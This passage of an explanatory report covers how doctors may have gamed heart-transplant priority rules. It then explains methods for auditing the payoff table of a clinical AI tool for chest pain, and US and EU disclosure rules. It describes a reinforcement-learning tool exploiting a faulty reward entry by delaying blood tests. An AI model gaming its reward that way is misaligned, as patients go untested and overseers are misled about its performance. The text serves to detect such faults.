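Being on a balloon pump was a proxy for urgency, and a reasonable one under the old rules, when patients on the pump had usually needed it. Once the pump could also help a patient get a donor heart sooner, doctors had a second reason to use it. The rule-makers seem to have anticipated some of this, because patients on the pump also had to meet strict criteria for blood pressure and flow to reach Status 2, a high priority level.

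Use of balloon pumps before transplant still rose by more than 300%, according to *Bridging Over Troubled Waters*, while use of long-term implanted pumps fell. Some of the increase may have been medically justified, because surgeons can insert a balloon pump through an artery near the shoulder, which lets patients walk and exercise while they wait.

The evidence on patients with less common heart conditions is harder to explain that way. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy* studied people with congenital heart disease and two diseases that stiffen or thicken the heart muscle. It notes that these patients don't generally benefit from the treatments that determine priority under the new rules. Most were Status 4 when they joined the list but tended to be Status 2 by the time of their transplant, apparently because of balloon pumps. The rules offered exceptions for these diseases, but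 those do not seem to have been the main route to Status 2.

Transplant rates rose significantly for two of the three groups, and short-term results did not get worse. The doctors may have used a pump because they believed, perhaps correctly, that the new rules ranked their patients too low. That would help their own patients, but it would not increase the number of donor hearts, so an equally ill patient whose doctor used the device only as intended would wait longer.

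Survival figures don't show how much of the shift was gaming. *Survival trends in heart transplant patients supported on ECMO and IABP* compared survival in two periods between 2013 and 2022. In the first, 71.1% of patients who had been on ECMO were alive 1,000 days after their transplant, against 86.3% of other patients. In the second, the figures were 81.0% and 83.9%. The gap could have narrowed because doctors started putting healthier patients on ECMO, but also because they got better at using it or because patients spent less time on it before a heart arrived.

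*Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* (2026) examined high-urgency patients who were not on ECMO. Three-year survival was similar before and after the policy change, and fewer patients died or deteriorated while waiting. Patients in the later period seemed sicker, which the study attributes mainly to the policy working as intended, and possibly to better devices that kept very ill people eligible for a transplant. But mechanical support had also become more common. If researchers count it as a sign of severe illness, a patient who receives it to gain priority will look sicker in the data.

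All these studies rely on national transplant records, which include the device and the patient's status but not why the doctor chose it. A stronger test would compare patients' blood pressure and heart function just before the pump was implanted. If the readings were milder after 2018 than before, the rules probably influenced the choice of device. But doctors have an incentive to take these measurements at a moment when the patient meets the criteria.

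Ranking patients by their condition before they received any device would remove much of the reward for using a pump. But a patient can become dependent on a pump days after that first assessment, and a score that ignored the device would then understate their urgency.

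## How to check a payoff table against clinical goals

Hospitals and health agencies used the cost algorithm and the liver score for some time before anyone measured their side effects. A team can find many faults in a payoff table much earlier, some with pen and paper. It makes sense to start with the simplest checks, because the later ones take months and some expose patients to the tool's mistakes.

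Suppose a hospital wants a tool for adults who arrive at its emergency department with chest pain. Every hour, the tool recommends sending the patient home, keeping them waiting, testing their blood for troponin, or referring them for an angiogram. Troponin is a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. An angiogram is an X-ray of the heart's arteries, taken through a thin tube. Doctors have written this payoff table, and the tool adds up the points without discounting:

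| Outcome or state | Points |
|---|---|
| Heart attack, sent for angiogram | +20 |
| Heart attack, sent home | −70 |
| No heart attack, sent for angiogram | −5 |
| No heart attack, sent home | +5 |
| Waiting, troponin result known | −1 per hour |
| Waiting, no troponin result | +1 per hour |

All the chest-pain numbers in this section are invented, and the last entry is deliberately wrong. It should be −1, because waiting is no better for an untested patient. The mistake comes from assuming that a patient with no abnormal result is doing fairly well.

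### Checks on paper

The team should first define each entry precisely enough that two people would classify the same patient the same way. "Heart attack, sent home" could mean a heart attack already under way when the patient left, or one that happened within 30 days. "No troponin result" could mean that nobody took blood, that the laboratory hasn't finished, or that the last result is a day old. Two doctors could classify 50 old cases independently, then rewrite any definition they often disagree on.

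The definitions should also cover the discount factor, the length of a step and what ends a case. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) looked closely at ten papers on training self-driving cars and found that only one thoroughly described these three things and the reward itself.

Next, the team should look for states that describe the records instead of the patient, such as "waiting, no troponin result". The value of such a state should be the average of what the patient might score if somebody had taken the measurement, as with the missing vital signs in the sepsis table. Every waiting patient with a troponin result scores −1, whatever the result, so the average is −1 and the +1 for having no result must be wrong. This check takes minutes, but it works only if the label makes the missing data obvious. The same mistake would be much harder to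 spot under the label "stable, low concern".

The third check is to calculate the decision thresholds. In a choice between an angiogram and sending the patient home, a needless angiogram loses 10 points and catching a heart attack gains 90, so the table favours an angiogram when the probability of a heart attack is above 10/100, or 10%. Clinicians can say whether they would accept nine needless angiograms to find one heart attack. If they would, the table passes this check with the mistake still in it, because neither entry for waiting affects this threshold.

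Comparing sending the patient home with ordering a blood test does expose the mistake. Suppose the test takes an hour and is always right. Testing first saves 90 points for each patient with a heart attack who would otherwise have been sent home. If the table subtracts 1 point for the hour's wait, testing is worthwhile when the chance of a heart attack is above 1/90, or 1.1%. If the table adds 1 point instead, testing scores higher than sending the patient home even when the chance is zero. The team therefore needs to check every pair of options, which is easy with three options but tedious with ten, since they make 45 pairs.

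The last calculation is to add up the payoffs over short and long cases. A healthy patient who goes home untested scores 6 after one hour and 17 after 12 hours, though no clinician would call the second case better. Under the corrected table, ten hours of waiting would lose as many points as a needless angiogram. Clinicians can judge whether that is reasonable more easily than they can say whether −1 an hour is the right number.

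Knox and colleagues published eight sanity checks for rewards, which overlap with these. The examples in the right-hand column are new.

| Problem to look for | Example for chest pain |
|---|---|
| Points for a method instead of an outcome | +3 for every heart tracing |
| An order of outcomes that people reject | A long wait without a test beats a short wait with one |
| The wrong tolerance for risk | A 40% threshold for an angiogram |
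| A loophole that a system can learn | Putting off the blood test |
| A missing outcome | No entry for bleeding after an angiogram |
| An outcome counted twice | A separate penalty for death on top of the −70 |
| Numbers tuned until the system behaves well | Changing −70 until the tool refers enough patients |
| An incomplete description | No stated discount factor |

Knox and colleagues treat the first four as definite faults and the others as warnings. They found points for methods in 13 of the 19 driving papers they reviewed. One reward penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian.

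Tuning was just as common. All eight teams that described how they designed their rewards had adjusted the numbers until the trained system did what they wanted. Such tuning can hide an error elsewhere in the system. Suppose the chest-pain tool refers too few patients because it underestimates their risk, and the team responds by changing the payoff for a missed heart attack from −70 to −200, which lowers the referral threshold to 4.3%. If someone later corrects the risk estimates, the tool will refer far too many patients, and the −200 will no longer match any clinician's view of how bad a missed heart attack is.

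The checks on paper probably take a few clinicians a day or two. They can't show what a trained system will do with the table, and they can easily miss an outcome that none of the clinicians has thought of.

### Comparing whole patient courses

People who struggle to put a number on a missed heart attack can often say which of two patients had better care. The team can therefore write short descriptions of whole courses of care, ask clinicians and patients to choose the better one in each pair, and check whether the table gives that one the higher total.

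Knox and colleagues did this for driving by comparing one obvious pair, a car that crashes halfway through its trip and a car that stays parked. Of the nine rewards they could calculate, seven gave the crash a higher score. For each reward, they then worked out the crash rate above which staying parked would score higher than driving. Even under the strictest reward, driving would still have scored higher for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17.

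Here are six courses for the chest-pain tool. "Tested" means that the troponin result arrives after the first hour.

| Patient | Course | Score as written | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heart attack | A: tested, home after two hours | 5 | 3 |
| No heart attack | B: never tested, home after eight hours | 13 | −3 |
| No heart attack | C: tested, needless angiogram after two hours | −5 | −7 |
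| Heart attack | D: tested, angiogram after two hours | 20 | 18 |
| Heart attack | E: never tested, angiogram after eight hours | 28 | 12 |
| Heart attack | F: never tested, home after one hour | −69 | −71 |

Suppose people prefer A to B to C for one kind of patient, and D to E to F for the other. That makes six pairs to check. The table as written matches these preferences on four pairs but reverses A and B, and D and E.

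The trajectory alignment coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025, turns this comparison into a number between −1 and 1:

coefficient = (agreements − disagreements) ÷ √((agreements + disagreements + pairs tied only in the table) × (agreements + disagreements + pairs tied only for people))

With no ties, the table as written scores (4 − 2) ÷ 6 = 0.33, and the corrected table scores 1.

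Each pair compares patients with the same illness because a comparison across illnesses can change without affecting the advice. For example, adding 100 points to both heart-attack outcomes would change how D compares with A, but it would change no advice. Similarly, Muslimani and colleagues proved that the safe extra points from the shaping theorem are guaranteed to leave the order of courses unchanged only if all the courses start from the same mix of states.

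A table can have a coefficient of 1 and still have a serious fault. If the corrected table had −20 for a missed heart attack instead of −70, it would still order all six pairs the way people do, but its threshold for an angiogram would be 20% instead of 10%. To detect this, the team has to ask people about groups of patients. Suppose 15 of 100 patients are having a heart attack, and the hospital must send either all 100 for an angiogram or all 100 home. Ignoring waiting time, angiograms for everyone score −125 with either table. Sending everyone home scores −625 with the −70 table and +125 with the −20 table, so the option people choose would show which table is closer to their values.

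In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether the coefficient helps people set the numbers. They asked 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners to tune eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. Systems trained with these weights landed on the pad 63% of the time when the practitioner had seen the coefficient and 20% when they had not. With only five or six people in each group, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Tuning was also slow, with practitioners changing the weights an average of 44 times with the coefficient and 50 times without it.

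One expert in that study judged 148 pairs of video clips. At two minutes a pair, judging as many pairs of patient courses would take each clinician about five hours. A hospital would also need patients to judge the pairs, since their answers may differ from the clinicians'. The method tests the payoff table only on the courses that somebody wrote down.

### Comparing two tables directly

If two groups of clinicians write separate tables, the team can measure how far apart they are without asking anyone to judge patient courses. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, developed a measure for this called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It has two stages:

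1. Remove from each reward any extra points of the safe kind, so that they can't affect the comparison.
2. Take a set of possible steps, such as "waiting, then sent home", and calculate the correlation between the points the two rewards give for each step.

The distance is √((1 − correlation) ÷ 2). It is 0 for rewards that always lead to the same best policies and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying every payoff in a table by ten does not change the distance.

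The main difficulty in measuring the distance between the faulty chest-pain table and the corrected one is that the result depends heavily on which steps are included. In a simplified calculation that skips the first stage and counts each of the six entries once, the correlation is 0.9997 and the distance is 0.013. The distance is this small because the tables differ by only 2 points in one entry, while other entries run from −70 to +20. But that 2-point difference can recur every hour a patient waits, so the distance would be larger if the set of steps included many hours of waiting, as real cases do.

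Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance between two rewards limits how much a system can lose by training on one when the other is correct. But the limit is loose. It is at least 16 ÷ (1 − discount factor) times the distance times the overall size of the reward. At a discount factor of 0.99, a distance of 0.013 would still allow a loss of about 21 times the reward's overall size.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC also scores rewards learned from data on steps unlike any in their training data, where their values can be inaccurate. A handwritten table avoids this problem because it gives the same points for a state however rarely patients enter it.

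EPIC takes little compute and can show whether five hospitals' tables fall into one group or two. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a larger group is more likely to be right, because several methods produced similar answers. That argument is less convincing when the tables come from doctors who trained together and may share a mistake. There is no known correct table for chest pain to compare with, so the team still needs people to judge patient courses.

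### Checks on the tool's advice

Once the tool works, the team can vary each number within the range of expert disagreement and see which advice changes. Suppose ten clinicians fill in the corrected table separately. The ranges below are for three entries, and the thresholds assume the other entries stay the same.

| Entry | Clinicians' range | Threshold for angiogram over home | Threshold for blood test over home |
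|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, sent home | −40 to −190 | 14.3% to 4.5% | 1.7% to 0.5% |
| No heart attack, sent for angiogram | −2 to −15 | 7.2% to 18.2% | 1.1% |
| Waiting, no troponin result | −0.5 to −3 | 10% | 0.6% to 3.3% |

The clinicians differ by 150 points on a missed heart attack and by only 2.5 points on an hour of waiting. The disagreement about waiting has more effect on who gets a blood test, though a committee would probably spend its meeting discussing the missed heart attack.

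The team can then run the tool on old cases and count the patients whose advice changes. If 200 of 1,000 patients have a risk between 0.6% and 3.3%, the value assigned to an hour's wait determines the advice for a fifth of the patients, and the clinicians should try to agree on that value. If only three patients are in that range, they can leave the value unsettled.

For a tool that calculates its advice from probabilities, this takes minutes. A tool trained by reinforcement learning needs a new training run for every change. Testing the highest and lowest value of each of the six entries, with five random seeds per value, would take 60 runs. Several seeds are necessary because, as Lu and colleagues found with their sepsis system, a new seed alone can change the advice considerably. Changing one number at a time misses the effects of changing several together, so the team should also test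 some random sets of values within the ranges.

The opposite approach is to start with the tool's behaviour and look for cases that score high but seem wrong, much as Ji and colleagues did with simulated sepsis stays. If the faulty entry were still in the table at this point, the highest-scoring healthy patients would be those who had waited longest without a blood test, and a doctor reading those cases would notice quickly. For tools that write their advice in sentences, the reviewers should include some who haven't seen the rubric.

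Knox and colleagues suggest confirming a suspected loophole by editing the case just enough to remove the bad behaviour, then scoring it again. A case in which a healthy patient goes home after eight hours without a test scores 13. If staff test the same patient in the first hour and change nothing else, the score is 1 − 7 + 5 = −1. The table therefore gives 14 more points for not testing, and the tool has learned not to test.

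A system can behave well in a test even if its payoff table is wrong. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a person who prefers A to B to C and a system whose reward ranks them A, C, B. The system correctly chooses A when it is available, but otherwise chooses C, the person's last choice. Similarly, a chest-pain tool might send every patient with a heart attack to the hospital's angiogram laboratory during the day. At night, when the laboratory is closed, its advice would depend on how the table ranks a transfer to another hospital against waiting until morning. The team should therefore repeat its tests with some options removed.

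These reviews need doctors' time and, for treatment tools, a simulator or past patient records. A simulator built from poor data can make bad advice look good. Reviewers who read only the strangest cases will miss a small error that affects every patient.

### Decision curve analysis

The checks so far compare the tool with people's opinions or with its own table. Decision curve analysis uses what happened to patients. Researchers count the correct and needless interventions that a tool would have led to, and put them on one scale by using the decision threshold as an exchange rate:

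net benefit = true positives ÷ n − (false positives ÷ n) × threshold ÷ (1 − threshold)

Here n is the number of patients. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares net benefit to the profit of a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars. At a 10% threshold, the exchange rate makes one case found worth nine needless interventions.

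Suppose 80 of 1,000 patients with chest pain are having a heart attack. The tool refers 72 of them for an angiogram, along with 180 patients who don't need one. At a 10% threshold, its net benefit is 0.072 − 0.180 × 1/9 = 0.052. That is as good as finding 52 heart attacks per 1,000 patients with no needless angiograms. The net benefit would be 0 if the tool referred nobody and −0.022 if it referred everybody.

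If the hospital's doctors refer 68 of the 80 patients with heart attacks and only 90 others, their net benefit is 0.058, and the tool no longer looks useful by comparison. It finds four more heart attacks than the doctors do but adds 90 needless angiograms, or 22.5 for each extra heart attack. The tool is better than the doctors only at thresholds below 4.3%, but the lowest threshold in the clinicians' range, which comes from the most cautious value for a missed heart attack, is 4.5%.

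A decision curve repeats the net benefit calculation over a range of thresholds. Vickers and colleagues recommend a model for clinical use only if it has the highest net benefit across the whole range that clinicians consider reasonable. For prostate biopsies, they end the range at 20% because they think nobody should demand a higher risk of serious cancer before agreeing to a biopsy.

A curve also reveals errors that the AUROC can't. If a developer divided every predicted risk by ten, the AUROC would stay the same, because the order of the patients would not change. But a man with a 40% risk of serious cancer would hear that his risk was 4% and might refuse a biopsy, so the net benefit would fall.

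The result still depends on what counts as a true positive. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral*, a 2026 study, used decision curves for a similar choice, whether patients should skip a CT scan and go straight to an angiogram. Its model predicts referral, so a true positive seems to be a patient whom doctors referred, whether or not the patient needed an angiogram. Its curves also extend to a threshold of 95%, at which one needless angiogram counts as much as 19 missed referrals.

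Decision curve analysis would have missed the mistake in the chest-pain table because net benefit counts only who gets an angiogram. A tool that kept everyone for 12 hours and then referred the right patients would score very well. Vickers and colleagues describe a correction for the harm of using a test or model. Clinicians say how many patients they would put through a perfect version of it to find one case, and researchers subtract 1 divided by that number from net benefit.

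In the corrected table, an hour of waiting loses 1 point and catching a heart attack gains 90, so each hour reduces the net benefit by 1/90, or 0.011. A 12-hour wait lowers the tool's net benefit from 0.052 to −0.081. But researchers would make this correction only if they had already noticed the long waits.

The analysis takes little work if the hospital has reliable records of who had a heart attack. Reliable records are harder to get for patients who went home, because some will have gone to another hospital when they became ill again.

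### Trials and monitoring

The chest-pain checks so far have all concerned heart attacks, but "no heart attack" includes patients with a torn aorta or a blood clot in the lung. Either can kill, and the table gives 5 points for sending such a patient home. Unless a careful reader notices this when defining the entries, the problem will appear only when the team measures something outside the table, such as deaths from any cause within 30 days. Other useful measures are bleeding after angiograms, total hours in the department and patients' own accounts of their care.

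The safest way to collect this information is a silent trial, in which the tool runs on current patients but staff don't see its advice, as in Dutta and colleagues' study of sepsis alerts. It shows whether the tool works with live data, including late laboratory results and missing entries. The hospital can also check what happened to patients the tool would have sent home, but those patients were treated according to their doctors' decisions, not the tool's advice. A patient with a torn aorta may survive because a doctor ordered a scan when the tool would have sent the patient home, so somebody has to read the records of cases where the doctor and the tool disagreed, as well as count the deaths. A silent trial also can't show how staff will react to the advice.

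A randomised trial can test whether the tool affects patients' outcomes. Chance decides which patients get care with the tool and which get care without it, so a difference in outcomes is probably due to the tool. Randomising whole departments or weeks is often better than randomising individual patients, because doctors who learn from the tool may treat all their patients differently.

The main obstacle to a trial is the number of patients it needs. By a standard calculation, each group needs about 2,300 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in missed heart attacks from 2% to 1%, and about 70,000 for the same chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 0.5% to 0.4%. Randomising departments instead of patients raises these numbers further. Most hospitals could therefore run a trial that measures waiting times and needless angiograms well but gives little information about deaths.

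A trial also tests only one version of a tool at one time. The hospital might later switch to a more sensitive troponin test, or start seeing healthier patients because a nearby clinic closed. After launch, the team should keep tracking the same outcomes as in the trial, and clinicians should review the table whenever a treatment changes. For example, a safer angiogram would make the −5 too harsh.

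It also helps to record how often staff overrule the tool, and why. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes a US pilot in which AI helps decide whether Medicare, the public insurer for older people, will approve a treatment in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so the clinicians reversed more than half of the cases the AI did not approve. The AI's suppliers receive part of the savings from denials. That is a good reason to ask what a supplier's tool was built to maximise, though it doesn't prove that the payments caused the errors.

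### What US and EU rules required in late 2026

A hospital that buys a tool can do most of these checks only if the developer shows it the payoff table. In late 2026, neither US nor EU rules guaranteed hospitals that access.

In the United States, the main disclosure rule covered electronic health record software with federal certification. From January 2025, developers whose certified software included a predictive tool had to give users 31 pieces of information about it. According to Nonalgorithmic, these covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, known risks, training data and performance, and how the developer would maintain it. The intended use comes closest to an objective, but a developer could state that a tool "helps doctors assess chest pain" without revealing the −70 or the +1 in its payoff table.

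In October 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, issued a rule called HTI-5 that removes this requirement. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives the effective date as 28 December 2026. The rule also ends the certification requirements on how developers manage the risks of these tools (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

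ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients, that the requirement discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. The first point is probably true, but some public comments said the real readers were the hospital staff who choose and oversee software. A large majority of the comments opposed removing the requirement. The FDA also doesn't review many of these tools, because they fall outside the legal definition of a medical device.

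The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to requiring disclosure of the objective. Annex IV requires developers of high-risk systems to state in their technical documentation "what the system is designed to optimise for". A payoff table would be a natural way to meet that requirement, although the Act doesn't specifically require one. Developers must keep this documentation for regulators but don't have to publish it or give it to hospitals. They must give hospitals instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. For AI in medical devices, these duties do not begin before August 2027.

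Hospitals can still ask for more in a contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 items into the purchase agreement and requiring them again with every update. For a tool with a payoff table, the agreement should also cover the full table, the definition of each state, the discount factor, the step length, what ends a case, and who chose the numbers. If the developer refuses, claiming the table is a trade secret, the hospital could ask it to run agreed patient courses through the table and report the totals. Those totals would be enough to show whether an untested patient scores more for every hour of waiting.
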